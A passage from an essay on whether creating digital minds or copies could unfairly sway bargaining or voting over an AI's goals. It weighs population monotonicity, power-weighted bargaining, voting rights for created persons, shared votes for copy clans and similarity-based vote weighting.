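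Thomson's work on bargaining with a changing number of parties includes a condition that rules out such windfalls. A solution is population monotonic if no incumbent gains when newcomers arrive and the opportunities stay the same. *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989) presents this as a form of solidarity. A newcomer's claims are as legitimate as anyone else's, and meeting them will usually require sacrifices from some incumbents, so the condition doesn't allow other incumbents to benefit.

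The Nash solution violates the condition. With one A supporter and one B supporter, each gets half. If a second B supporter arrives, the solution maximises (1 − x)x², where x is B's share, and so gives B two-thirds. The first B supporter has gone from 1/2 to 2/3 and the A supporter has fallen to 1/3, although the resources haven't grown. The first B supporter gains because the newcomer wants the same thing. If the parties were dividing money that each would keep, a newcomer would leave every incumbent with less, and the Nash solution would satisfy the condition.

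Two rival solutions satisfy it in general. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every party the same fraction of the most it could gain, and the egalitarian solution gives every party the same gain. In the 60-40 example, every supporter could gain at most 1, and each A supporter gets 1 − x while each B supporter gets x. Both solutions therefore set x at 1/2, and B's share stays at 1/2 however many copies its side adds.

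These solutions protect against copying by ignoring how many people hold each view. A and B each get half whether B has 40 supporters out of 100 or only one. People who want the AI to bargain for many parties because each person deserves a say may find this harder to accept than the copying.

Population monotonicity also allows a clan of copies to gain as a whole, because it only compares each incumbent's own payoff before and after new parties join. If money is divided equally, someone who copies herself ends up with less, as the condition requires, but she and her copies together end up with more.

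Designed beings can also get round this condition, because it applies only when newcomers leave the incumbents' opportunities unchanged. A being that must get more than 0.4 for B rules out every agreement that gives B less. If one such being joins the B side, both the Kalai–Smorodinsky and the egalitarian solutions move B's share from 1/2 to 0.7. The egalitarian solution is also not scale-invariant. It compares gains directly, so a being that is hard to please gets more. Suppose a new B supporter gains only a quarter as much as other people from any given share. If B's share is x, equalising the newcomer's gain with an A supporter's requires x/4 = 1 − x, which gives B 80%. In principle, the solution limits the older B supporters to the same small gain, but they also want project B, so giving it 80% of the resources benefits them more.

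Under a population-monotonic solution, no incumbent can gain from an arrival that leaves opportunities unchanged, and many will lose. This solidarity removes a bystander's motive for encouraging others to create new parties, but it can also give all incumbents a shared reason to keep newcomers out, even those with good claims.

### Making weight follow power

One reply is that a party's bargaining weight should reflect how much it can help or harm the others. States don't make concessions to people who can do neither. If newly made minds own and control nothing, their Nash weight should be zero. Any gain raised to the power of zero is 1, so adding a million of them wouldn't change the product, and B would stay at 40%.

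The reply also deals with parties that split their existing power among more beings. If B's 40 supporters each have one unit of power and share it with 100 copies, B's side still has 40 units against A's 60. Newcomers that bring new power do increase a side's share. If digital workers earned enough to have half as much power each as an ordinary person, 100 of them would raise B's total from 40 to 90 and its share to 60%. Defenders of the reply could accept this, since A's side would have to take those workers into account under any rules.

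However, giving a party zero weight isn't enough to make it harmless. In Kıbrıs's formula, even a party with no weight must do at least as well as it would without a deal. If a weightless being would get 0.9 without a deal, the others would still have to give B 90%. To prevent this, the rule must also ignore the being's refusal, which makes sense if the being really can't stop the others.

A side can also gain from the bargaining procedure. Vidal-Puga considers two players who can share a prize of 1 only if they both agree, so each expects a half. A third player, who adds nothing to what any group can achieve, then joins the second player's side. If all three have an equal chance to make the proposal, his formula gives the first player 1/3, the second 7/12 and the newcomer 1/12. The second player gains because the newcomer gives their side another chance to propose. A designer who wants powerless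 beings to add nothing therefore has to keep them from making proposals as well as set their weights to zero.

Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge a case for weighting parties by their power. If everyone has an equal say, a powerful party with good alternatives gets no more weight than a party with neither, so it may have no reason to cooperate. Weights based on bargaining would avoid this and also stop beings with enormous needs from dominating the result. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that this approach comes "perilously close to" the principle that might makes right.

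The rule takes weight from anyone without power, not only from created beings. Suppose 30 of A's 60 supporters are children, or too poor or ill to affect what the others do. A's total falls to 30, and B gets 40/70, or about 57%, without creating anybody. The rule would also give parties a reason to build power before the talks and weaken their opponents.

Shulman and Bostrom add that power-based weights give no guidance to parties who want to help the vulnerable whatever their bargaining power. A new mind that owns nothing and runs on somebody else's hardware is about as vulnerable as a person could be. Under these weights, it would get something only if a powerful party cared about it. That party would most likely be its maker, who may have wanted it only for its vote.

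## If the new beings are real persons, is outvoting the others with them unfair?

In a democracy, a person's vote does not depend on what she owns or how much trouble she could cause. If created constituents are persons, they seem to deserve a vote on the same terms. Shulman and Bostrom write that democratic principles would entitle digital minds to political control, including control over property rights and payments from the state, if they formed an enormous majority. On this view, the B side's 21 newcomers are 21 more people who want B, and A's supporters have lost fairly.

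### The case for counting newcomers fully

Shulman and Bostrom rely on two principles that Bostrom and Yudkowsky proposed in 2014. Both concern moral status, which a being has if its interests matter for its own sake. Under the principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they run on, such as neurons or silicon. Under the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, the same is true if they differ only in how they came into existence. A mind copied last week to win a vote therefore has the same moral status as an otherwise identical mind that took thirty years to grow up.

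*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the substrate principle covers only beings with the same conscious experience. Someone who thinks only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept the principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests. So the principles help a digital mind only once people agree it is conscious.

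Even then, equal moral status does not guarantee an equal vote. Bostrom and Shulman note that beings with the same status may deserve different treatment. For example, a doctor might give a life-saving drug to a younger patient who will benefit from it for longer, and parents owe more to their own children than to other people's. The forum post adds that disabled people can claim benefits that others cannot, which few people call discrimination, so a state could pay humans more than digital minds if humans need more to live on. But these examples don't carry over easily to voting, because people don't get extra votes for having greater needs or family ties.

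Humans might still claim a right to favour their own kind, as states favour their own citizens over needier foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once used similar arguments to justify oppressing other human groups. They add that loyalty to one's community would not exclude digital minds that belong to it. Someone may be closer to her AI assistant than to a human stranger on the other side of the world.

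Moral status alone doesn't determine who should get a vote. That also requires a theory of who should take part in which democratic decisions, a question political theorists call the boundary problem. Bowman (2022), in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, describes the two usual answers. The all affected principle holds that everyone whom a decision affects in a relevant way should have a say in it, while the all subjected principle holds that everyone subject to the decision should. A powerful AI would presumably affect every digital mind, and if it enforced rules, digital minds would be subject to them too. In the same volume, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg conclude that neither principle excludes AIs as such. They think an AI would also have to meet certain standards of agency and of being a proper object of political concern, and they are unsure whether any ever will.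 A copy of an adult human's mind looks like the strongest candidate.

Neither principle makes a person's say depend on why she exists. The political philosopher Robert Goodin gives a reason to be suspicious of anyone who wants to add that condition. In his paper for Bowman's volume, he says that voters resist extending the vote because each new voter reduces the weight of their own votes. Before Britain's Reform Act of 1832, a radical newspaper hoped that the people who gained the vote would help the poor to get it too, but the middle-class people who gained it were in no hurry to do so.

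However, both principles assume a given population and don't settle whether one party may choose it. Goodin quotes the theorist Frederick Whelan's worry that the outcome of even a fair vote depends partly on earlier, undemocratic decisions about who belongs to the community. Creating 21 voters would be a decision of this kind. Gustaf Arrhenius suggests that "guardian angels" should vote on behalf of future persons whom today's decisions affect. He finds that some versions of the all affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare. An electorate with such guardians might well vote to create more beings, which would in effect give those beings a say in their own creation.

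### What the outvoted could object to

The most obvious objection is that B's side has turned money into votes. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, imagines an AI that costs $10 a month to run. Nobody knows what a digital person would cost, but at that price 21 newcomers would cost $210 a month. In an electorate of 100 million with the same split, the newcomers would cost about $200 million a month. If people set the AI's goals only once, the newcomers would need to exist for only one month, after which their maker would have no use for them.

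Money already affects elections through campaigning, but voters can ignore a campaign. Raising extra children to gain votes is slow, even for the rich. A rich party could pay for sympathetic immigrants to travel, but the state would have to admit them and give them the vote. Baum points out that markets give more weight to the values of the rich, so people accept unequal weight in some places. One person, one vote is supposed to keep unequal weight out of elections, but the rich could bring it back by creating voters, even though each voter would still have one vote.

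A's supporters have also lost their equal influence over who joins the electorate. Voters usually choose the government that sets the rules on immigration, and millions of parents decide separately whether to have children, mostly for reasons unrelated to elections. Here, the B side made the decision alone. If A's supporters could afford to create just as many minds, they could keep their lead of 20 and would have less to complain about, though both sides would have spent a great deal without changing that lead. Each person's share of the vote has also fallen from 1/100 to 1/121, but this alone doesn't deny A's supporters an equal say, because births and immigration have the same effect and an equal say means as much say as everyone else has, not a fixed share.

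The original population may not be a fair starting point either. Baum notes that Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger part of humanity without genocide, and that an AI that counts only the living would reward the killers' side with extra representation. A majority therefore can't assume it came by its numbers fairly, though this doesn't give the B side a right to skew the count further.

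The newcomers might have the strongest complaint, because somebody made them as instruments. Parents, too, have children for mixed reasons, such as wanting an heir or care in old age. Baum notes that Israel has long pursued a fertility policy aimed partly at maintaining a Jewish majority. People disagree about such policies, but it would be strange to take the vote away from people born because of them. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that people would probably owe more to AIs they had created than they ordinarily owe to other humans. If that is right, taking away a created being's vote would punish it for what its maker did.

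A designed being's vote might look like a second vote for its maker. Shulman and Bostrom compare designing a mind's preferences with shaping a child's. People routinely teach children to respect their parents and institutions, but many would object to engineering sperm and eggs for a particular disposition, because this would bypass the child's own mind. They see two differences in the digital case. Programmers may have no natural default to leave alone, so they have to give a mind some preferences. A digital mind might also be free of the hidden inclinations that could make an engineered child miserable.

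Both differences bear on whether the designer wrongs the new being, but they do little to make the vote fairer to the people it outvotes. The designer has to give the being some preferences, but that doesn't justify choosing ones that win an election. A copy's opinions have a better origin than designed ones. The original formed them by living and arguing, and the copy holds them for the same reasons, but 21 copies still express only one person's judgement.

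Speed, cost and predictability help explain why creating digital voters seems worse than having children. If the newcomers took 18 years to reach voting age, A's supporters would have time to persuade them or change the law. Cost determines who can create voters, and how many. Predictability matters most, because newcomers who split evenly between A and B would not help the B side, however fast and cheap they were to make. But some human voters are very predictable too, and democracies do not test people for independence of mind before letting them vote.

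These differences are about what the maker can do, not what the newcomers are. They support a complaint against the B side, and perhaps limits on whom it may create. Such limits are easier to justify than limits on immigration, because deciding not to create somebody wrongs nobody, whereas turning away an immigrant can harm a person who already exists. But once the 21 newcomers exist, differences in speed, cost or predictability do not seem to make any of them less entitled to a say.

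### If humans could duplicate themselves

Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing a rule for digital minds by asking whether people would endorse it for humans in similar circumstances. They imagine that people could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and have a baby every few minutes. A few people would then bankrupt the welfare system, so societies would probably limit how fast people could reproduce, perhaps by making prospective parents post a bond to cover their children's needs. In a second example, if humans could make exact duplicates of themselves, countries would probably change their constitutions so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most duplicates, for instance by making people share their voting power with their copies. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if such rules would be acceptable for humans, similar ones may be acceptable for digital minds.

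This is a good answer to the charge of prejudice, because a rule that people would also apply to humans who could copy themselves does not single out digital minds for being digital. But in the example of the babies, the restrictions fall on the parents, and the children presumably grow up to have full votes, whereas in the example of the duplicates, the copies themselves get less than a full vote. The obvious explanation is that children grow up to have their own opinions, while duplicates start with their maker's.

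The test depends on a guess about what humans would accept, and humans have accepted many unfair rules. Many of the people who gained the vote in 1832 would have endorsed a rule that kept out the poor. In the duplicates example, the people who change the constitution all exist before the duplicates do. It would be fairer to ask what they would choose if they did not know whether they would be originals or duplicates. They might still want some limit, since a richer person's copies could outvote a duplicate as easily as an original, but they would be less willing to leave duplicates with almost no say.

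The test also assumes that everyone is equally able to copy themselves. If all humans could do so, a limit on copying would restrict the freedom of the people imposing it. But if only digital minds can, biological humans lose nothing under a limit and may be too ready to impose one.

Some digital minds might have no useful human counterpart. Schwitzgebel imagines a being that is one individual on Monday, divides into a thousand on Tuesday and merges again on Wednesday, keeping the memories of all thousand. If each copy had a vote, the being could divide just before an election. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Strange Intelligence*, argues that any ethical system based on individual rights needs stable, countable persons. Humans have never had to decide how many people they are, so asking what they would accept gives little guidance here.

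### Who decides what counts as manipulation

Suppose a vote is held on whether the B side has cheated. If people vote in their own interests, the original 100 would condemn creating the newcomers by 60 to 40, but the enlarged electorate would approve it by 61 to 60.

Baum argues that this circularity is unavoidable. A standard for telling good manipulation from bad affects society's aggregate values, so the AI's designers can't derive the standard from those values and have to get it from somewhere else. The standard would have to cover making allies as well as killing rivals, since Baum counts both as manipulation.

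Baum suggests three grounds for calling a manipulation good or bad. The first is whether an existing social choice process supports or opposes it, for example through a country's laws. The second is whether it makes the rules on standing, measurement or aggregation better or worse. Women's suffrage, for example, improved the rules on standing. The third is whether it is right or wrong under an ethical theory that does not rest on social choice.

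If the rule is that every living adult counts, killing people is neutral on the second of these grounds, because the dead no longer have standing. Creating adults is neutral too, because the same rule still covers everyone alive. Baum can condemn killing by pointing to laws against it. But a country without digital minds may have no law against creating voters, and if it had one, enough newcomers could repeal it. Judging the creation of voters then requires an outside ethical theory, and these theories conflict. A utilitarian might welcome 21 more happy lives, while someone who cares more about political equality might object to how the B side got its majority.

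Baum also considers taking some decisions out of society's hands. An AI could aim mainly to maximise the total quality of experience, and follow society's choices only when doing so would not reduce that total much. But Baum notes that a party could manipulate such an AI too, by changing how much beings can experience. The B side could create beings that would feel ecstatic if B won, without needing to give them a vote.

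### Protection without a vote

The law could protect created constituents without giving them a say over the AI's goals, just as it already protects children and foreign visitors, who cannot vote. The B side then could not win a vote by creating constituents, and could not delete them afterward.

But this only works if the protections are limited. If the AI had to promote everything good for the newcomers, the B side could design beings that would be miserable without B, and the AI would have to choose B for their sake. Limiting the protections to a short list, such as freedom from torture, slavery and deletion, would prevent this. Large numbers of newcomers would still use up resources, even if they had no influence on what the AI did with the rest.

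Schwitzgebel, in *Debatable AI Persons*, discusses a similar arrangement he calls patchy rights, in which AIs that might be persons would have full rights in some areas and none in others. He thinks withholding the rights to vote and reproduce would be easier to defend than withholding the rights to speak, travel, and be protected from robbery, assault and murder. If AIs could reproduce easily and had full voting rights, the political effects could be enormous and unpredictable. He is less sure about property. AIs that owned nothing would depend on other people's goodwill, which might amount to slavery in practice, but unlimited property could give them great power. He suggests a generous cap on income and wealth as a possible compromise.

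Schwitzgebel discusses AIs whose personhood is uncertain, and he thinks giving even these AIs only some rights would be oppressive if they turned out to be persons. This is harder to defend if everyone agrees that they are persons. Children eventually get the vote, and most foreign visitors can vote at home, but a created adult might never be able to vote anywhere. People without votes also depend on voters to keep protecting them.

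An AI might protect beings without a vote more reliably than voters would. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AIs could enforce permanent treaties and constitutions, using exact copies of minds committed to protecting, for example, minority rights. But they also point out that what is good for an AI can be very different from what is good for a human. If humans wrote the protections and got them wrong, the beings couldn't vote to correct the mistake, and a permanent treaty would make it last. Protection without a vote may be acceptable for a while, for example until the new beings have had time to form their own views, but it doesn't seem like a fair permanent arrangement for persons.

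Humans might one day need the same kind of protection from a digital majority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that one solution may be to create a supermajority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the rights of humans and animals. These minds, too, would be created so that their preferences would decide the outcome. Shulman and Bostrom defend this protection by comparing humans to other minorities that are expensive to support, including the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. They add that the digital minds would endorse the arrangement. But the B side's newcomers would endorse B as well, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that engineered consent is not a reliable safeguard. If creating minds to protect humans is more acceptable than creating minds to win B, it must be because protecting humans is a better cause, and the vote can't be the basis for that judgement.

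### When nobody knows whether they are persons

Schwitzgebel expects people to build AIs whose personhood is debatable, meaning that people could reasonably think they deserve the same moral consideration as humans or far less. AI may advance faster than the study of consciousness, in which some theorists think even fundamental particles are conscious and others doubt that dogs are.

Schwitzgebel calls the result the full rights dilemma. If people deny these AIs full rights and they are persons, owning them is slavery and deleting them is killing, possibly on a scale of millions or billions. If people grant them full rights and they are not persons, humans may sacrifice things that matter for machines that have no interests. In his example, rescuers at a fire would have to save six robots and let five humans die. Full rights would presumably include the vote. In the 60-40 example, refusing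 to count the 21 newcomers might disenfranchise 21 people, while counting them might let the B side win on the votes of 21 machines.

A possible compromise is to weight each vote by the probability that the voter is a person, so an AI with a 15% chance of being one would get 15% of a vote. Schwitzgebel objects that AIs who are persons would then be second-class citizens, with less than a sixth of the vote they deserve, while AIs that are not persons could still outvote humans if there were enough of them. Under this rule, the B side would need 134 newcomers instead of 21 to add more than 20 votes (134 × 0.15 = 20.1). At $10 a month each, they would cost $1,340 a month.

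The compromise looks even worse under majority rule. If the 134 newcomers are all of one kind, probably either all of them are persons or none are. B wins by 60.1 to 60, even though there is an 85% chance that none of the newcomers is a person, in which case most of the real people support A. The weighting was meant to reflect doubt about the newcomers, but the B side can cancel its effect by making more of them.

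People would also have to agree on the probability. At 10%, the B side would need 201 newcomers, and at 20% it would need only 101, so each side would have a reason to argue for the figure that suited it. In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could justify such figures precisely or get others to agree on them.

Schwitzgebel thinks patchy rights might be the best option if AIs of this kind exist, but he would prefer that people not create them. He and Garza propose a "Design Policy of the Excluded Middle", under which people would build only AIs that clearly are persons, and treat them as persons, or AIs that clearly are not. He admits that the policy could rule out some of the most advanced and valuable projects, and that it would need an unlikely degree of cooperation among companies and governments. The policy would also leave the B side free to create beings that everyone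 recognises as persons, which would have the strongest claim to a vote.

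## Could copies share one vote or count for less?

Copies could have a say without adding to their side's total if they shared a single vote. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a rule of this kind, and a commenter on *Ideas wanted* had proposed a more definite version in 2013. Under the commenter's rule, everyone who has a vote keeps it, but anyone who makes a copy splits their voting power with the copy, so the total never changes. If copies vote as their originals would, the political balance shifts only when somebody changes their mind.

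In the 60-40 example, suppose one B supporter makes 21 copies of herself. The 22 members of her copy clan then share one vote, about 0.045 each, and A still wins by 60 to 40. B also keeps its 40% chance in a weighted lottery and its 40% of the seats in a moral parliament. Copying can now only hurt B. If half the clan switched to A, the result would be 60.5 to 39.5. The rule also works for beings that divide into a thousand just before an election and merge again afterwards, because they have one vote throughout.

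How a shared vote is divided matters once copies make copies. Suppose a woman makes one copy, which later makes nine of its own. If all 11 share the vote equally, the copy and its nine copies control ten-elevenths of it. Any faction could then take over the shared vote by copying itself, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. If each act of copying divides only the copier's own share, the woman keeps half a vote and the other ten share the rest. But then the order matters. If she makes ten copies one after another and halves her share each time, the first copy gets half a vote and the tenth gets 1/1,024, although the two may be almost identical.

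A later proposal covers moral weight (how much a being's interests count) as well as votes. It appears in a reply to *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, a LessWrong post by Wei Dai. Each person would receive one vote and one unit of moral weight at birth, and would keep both if she moved her mind to a computer. If she made copies, they would have to decide whether one of them holds the moral weight or they divide it, and how to cast their one vote.

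Making copies share moral weight is far harsher than making them share a vote. If 100 copies had one unit of moral weight between them, torturing one of them would be only a hundredth as bad as torturing someone who had never made a copy. Preventing vote-packing doesn't require this, because an AI could give the copies a single share of influence over its goals and still protect each of them from torture as fully as anyone else.

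### A clan as one bargaining party

The equivalent in Nash bargaining is to treat the clan as one party. If each of its 22 members has a Nash weight of 1/22, and B's share of the resources is x, each member contributes a factor of x^(1/22) to the product. Multiplying the 22 factors gives x, which is what the original contributed alone, so B's share stays at 40%. The joint-bargaining paradox, in which parties lose by merging, here removes the clan's gain from making copies.

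Dividing the weight is not enough. If each copy could refuse a deal separately, B's side could still alter one of them to be content without a deal, and so force the others to give B more. The clan therefore needs one right to refuse, one disagreement point and one right to make proposals.

The clan also needs a single set of preferences to bargain with. Its members will easily agree on one the day after copying, but decades later some may support A. If the clan bargains for what most of its members want, no one represents those A supporters. If they leave and bargain for themselves, they need their own right to refuse, and the B side could stage such a departure to get an extra refusal.

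The best argument for treating a clan as a unit may be Bostrom and Shulman's reason for thinking that related AI instances may share some rights and responsibilities, for example over intellectual property or reputation. People hold a person responsible for what she did decades ago, even though she may have changed a great deal since, and two AI instances can be more alike than a person and her younger self. A new copy may even remember agreeing to share its vote.

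This argument weakens as the copies become less alike. It fails if somebody copies a person against her will, which Bostrom and Shulman warn could happen to digital minds. Supporters of A could steal a B supporter's mind, make 99 copies and alter them to favour A. If all 100 shared her vote equally, she would keep a hundredth of it and A would gain the other 99 hundredths. Lawmakers would need to make an exception for stolen minds, and then decide how much say the 99 copies should have.

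### Are identical copies one subject or several?

Sharing one vote would be easier to defend if identical copies were one subject. In a 2006 paper on the quantity of experience, Bostrom argues that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, a view he calls Duplication. He argues against Unification, the view that there is only one experience.

Bostrom's main argument against Unification is that, if it were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so nobody could object to the copying on that ground. He finds this implausible. He adds that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere already. Unification would then imply that no one can cause any new pain or pleasure.

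Unification would also make it harder to learn from observation. In an infinite universe, somebody somewhere will misread any measurement in any possible way. People can still trust their instruments, because accurate readings are far more common than mistaken ones. But if identical experiences count only once, the many accurate readings count as only a few, and people lose this reason to trust their instruments.

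Wei Dai's post gives a reason to doubt that each identical copy counts in full. In his thought experiment, all humans live in a simulation, and 100 identical copies of it are running in perfect step. The organisation that runs them is short of money. It can shut down 99 copies and keep one for certain, or accept a 99% chance of losing them all for a 1% chance of keeping all 100. On average, one copy survives either way, so someone who adds up the value of each copy should be indifferent. Wei Dai prefers to save one for certain, and guesses that most people would too. He takes this to show that people intuitively see little value in extra identical copies as long as one survives.

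The preference has other explanations. Many people would probably also choose to save one of 100 *different* worlds for certain, because they care about avoiding total extinction. Some commenters on the post attributed the choice to risk aversion, and one pointed out that human intuitions evolved in a world where nobody could copy people. Wei Dai offers no solution and says some of his own ideas conflict with the intuition.

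It may be impossible to count copies. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* uses the name Ignore-Copies for the view that an experience has no well-defined number of physical copies, so the number cannot matter. Bostrom's examples show how hard counting would be. He imagines a computer that runs a conscious mind, and then splits every wire and component lengthwise with a thin sheet of insulation, so that each half can run the program independently. He concludes that there are now two streams of experience. If the separation were less reliable or less complete, there could in some sense be a fractional number. If every stream of experience had a vote, B's side could gain votes by splitting its computers in this way.

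Even a firm answer would not settle how many votes copies should have. Votes go to persons, and Bostrom leaves open whether two identical brains belong to one person or two. Babies have experiences of their own, but that doesn't entitle them to vote. The puzzle also applies only to copies that stay exactly alike. Copies that lead separate lives soon have different experiences, so they are separate subjects on either view.

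The answer depends on what voting is for. Copies add little to the wisdom of a crowd, but in the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo points out that this does not matter if the outcome should depend on everyone's preferences. Sebo compares the result to the tyranny of the majority, which is worrying but may still be what democracy requires. On that view of voting, giving copies less weight needs some other justification.

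### Slow and fast minds

A rich party could also change how fast its members run. Schwitzgebel imagines an AI who saves money by running her duplicates at a tenth of normal speed, so each has a tenth as many thoughts, joys and pains in a year as a human. He asks whether each would deserve a tenth of a vote.

If slow minds each had a full vote, creating them would be a cheap way to win. At low speeds, the cost of running a mind is roughly proportional to its speed, so B's supporters could run the 21 newcomers they need at a tenth of full speed on hardware for just over two full-speed minds. Weighting votes by speed would give those newcomers only 2.1 votes in total, but it would reward B's supporters for speeding up. If all 40 were digital and ran 1.6 times as fast as A's supporters, B would win by 64 to 60 without any new minds. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could run at least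 thousands of times faster than humans, and one B supporter at a thousand times normal speed would outvote everybody else combined.

One argument for giving fast minds more votes, noted in a reply to *Ideas wanted*, is that a politician's four-year term would last 40 subjective years for a mind that ran ten times as fast as a human. Another reply answered that if minds can pay to run faster, giving fast minds more votes would give the rich more power. Democracies also ignore similar differences among humans. A 20-year-old may have to live with a decision for 60 years and a 90-year-old for only a few, but each has one vote.

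The case for giving slow minds less is even weaker when people set an AI's goals permanently. A mind that runs at a tenth of the speed for ten times as long has just as much experience in the end. If it can also change speed at will, its speed on election day is a poor guide to how much the decision will affect it. If a clan of copies shares one vote, their maker can't gain more votes by slowing them down, but could still gain votes by creating slow designed beings.

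### Giving similar voters less weight

Vote-sharing depends on knowing who is a copy of whom. A rule could instead look at how similar voters are, whatever their origins. Suppose that similarity runs from 0, for two voters with nothing relevant in common, to 1, for two identical ones. A simple rule gives each voter a weight of

1 / (the sum of that voter's similarities to all voters, including themselves).

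Someone who resembles nobody else has a weight of 1/1 = 1. Two identical voters who resemble nobody else have a weight of 1/2 each. In a group of 1,000 beings with a similarity of 0.1 between every pair, each being's similarities, including its similarity of 1 to itself, add up to 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9. Each therefore has a weight of 1/100.9, and together they count as 1,000/100.9, or about 9.9 voters.

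| Similarity between each pair | Combined weight of 1,000 beings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 91 |
| 0.001 | 500 |

The rule works well against exact copies, but small changes in measured similarity can greatly change a group's weight. If a maker could reduce measured similarity from 0.1 to 0.001 by giving each copy different hobbies, a different accent and a few different memories, the group's weight would rise from 9.9 to about 500.

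The rule also affects people who haven't made any copies. In the 60-40 example, suppose that any two people on the same side have a similarity of 0.1 and people on opposite sides have a similarity of 0. A's weight is 60/(1 + 59 × 0.1), or 8.7, and B's is 40/(1 + 39 × 0.1), or 8.2. A's lead shrinks from 20 votes to about half a vote. One new B supporter who resembles nobody would put B ahead by 9.2 to 8.7, so B's side would do best to design a mind that supports B but is otherwise as unlike existing people as possible.

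Copying an existing B supporter has the opposite effect. If she makes 21 exact copies of herself, B has 61 supporters to A's 60, but B's total weight falls from 8.2 to about 6.4. She and her copies together count for less than one vote, and each copy raises the similarity scores of the other 39 B supporters, which lowers their weights. A's side could therefore reduce B's weight by copying B's supporters.

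Applying the discount only within copy clans would prevent this kind of sabotage and leave everyone else with a full vote. If every pair in a clan has similarity s, the clan can't count for more than 1/s votes, however many members it has. In the 60-40 example, the other 39 B supporters have 39 votes, so the clan needs more than 21 to beat A. It can't reach that if similarity stays above about 0.048, but at a similarity of 0.01 its founder needs to make only 26 copies.

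### Duplicate donors and duplicate answers

Similar discounts exist for other purposes. In quadratic funding, a sponsor tops up donations to public projects so that each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. One gift of $100 brings a project $100, while 100 people giving $1 each bring it $10,000. A donor who could divide her $100 among 100 copies of herself would gain her project an extra $9,900.

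*Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* (Miller, Weyl and Erichsen, 2023) introduces versions of quadratic funding that resist collusion. One idea in the 2022 paper behind them, *Beyond Collusion Resistance*, is to discount pairs of donors who have social ties. *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design* (Miller, Kanich and Weyl, 2024) presents a related scheme as a framework for public decisions in general, including decisions about AI alignment. But social ties are a poor guide to copying, since two copies who have never met may have none, while old friends have many even if they disagree about everything. Discounting donors also reduces only a subsidy from the sponsor, and nobody has the same claim to that money as to a vote.

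The closest work on AI training concerns duplicate answers rather than duplicate voters. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and an algorithm uses their choices to learn a reward function that scores how good each answer is. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that adding near-duplicates of an answer can substantially change the scores a standard algorithm produces. They propose weighting each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. With this weighting, they prove, the effect of adding an answer shrinks toward zero as that answer gets closer to an existing one, assuming that people's preferences vary smoothly and the data reflect them accurately.

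Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on one prompt, "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the answers and stood in for people who cared about food, art and romance to different degrees. Under the standard algorithm, adding near-duplicate answers changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art. With the new weights, the scores stayed roughly the same. They say this example does not show how common the problem is in practice.

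It would be risky to weight voters in the same way. In one of Procaccia and colleagues' examples, three answers lie at three corners of a square, and the top right one has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate just to its left barely changes the other two weights, but the newcomer gets 0.395 and the original drops to 0.025. This is harmless for answers, since the two are almost the same. If they were voters, an existing person would have lost nearly all their voting weight to the newcomer. The guarantee also covers only very close duplicates, so a maker could get around it by making copies differ more.

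Procaccia and colleagues give near-duplicate answers less weight because those answers add little information about what people want. Giving an answer less weight doesn't wrong it. A voter who agrees with many others also adds little information, but most people think she should still have a full vote.

### Who would lose out

Sharing votes by ancestry can be very unfair to copies that have grown apart. Schwitzgebel imagines an AI person called Shriya who duplicates herself. One Shriya works as a scientist while the other stays home to raise a child, and they become very different people. He thinks the duplicate should probably get half of the original's money, but should have just as much right to rescue, healthcare and free speech. People can divide money without treating anyone as inferior, which isn't true of protection from assault. A vote seems to be at least partly a protection of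 this kind, since someone with a hundredth of a vote is not the political equal of someone with a whole one.

In a clan of 100 that shared one vote, each member would have a hundredth of a vote, even if they had separated 40 years earlier and now disagreed about most things. Human identical twins may have the same genes, parents and schools and hold nearly the same opinions, but each has a full vote. A state that gave digital twins only half a vote each would need a reason for treating them differently. It could say that nobody makes human twins to win elections, but that is an objection to what the copies' maker did.

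A state could defend giving copies less voting power on practical grounds, without considering them inferior. Bostrom and Shulman suggest there could be overriding practical reasons to limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, because this would reduce the incentive to make them. That may justify the rule when the copies are new, but it becomes less convincing the longer they have lived separate lives.

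One response is to give copies a larger share of a vote as they diverge, but this requires a way to measure divergence. Someone could easily give copies different memories, tastes or personalities without changing their support for B. One reply to *Ideas wanted* warned that people would too easily get round any required percentage of divergence. Measuring political opinions instead would penalise copies for honestly continuing to agree. Another reply objected that if a government decided how newcomers must differ from their makers so that they would vote differently, it might as well skip the vote and set the policy itself.

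How long copies have lived apart is harder to fake than personality, but it only partly settles how many votes they should get. Schwitzgebel considers two duplicates who separated 20 years ago and have lived almost identical lives in parallel virtual worlds. He suggests that the death of one might still be much like an ordinary human death, because each has lived a life and has relationships with particular people. If so, each may also deserve a full vote, even though they have hardly diverged by any measure of similarity.

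### Designed beings have no original

B's side could avoid sharing votes within a clan by designing 21 new minds instead of copying anyone. The obvious fix is to make the designer share her vote with the minds she designs. If a B supporter designed 21 minds, she and they would each have 1/22 of a vote, and B would still have 40 votes.

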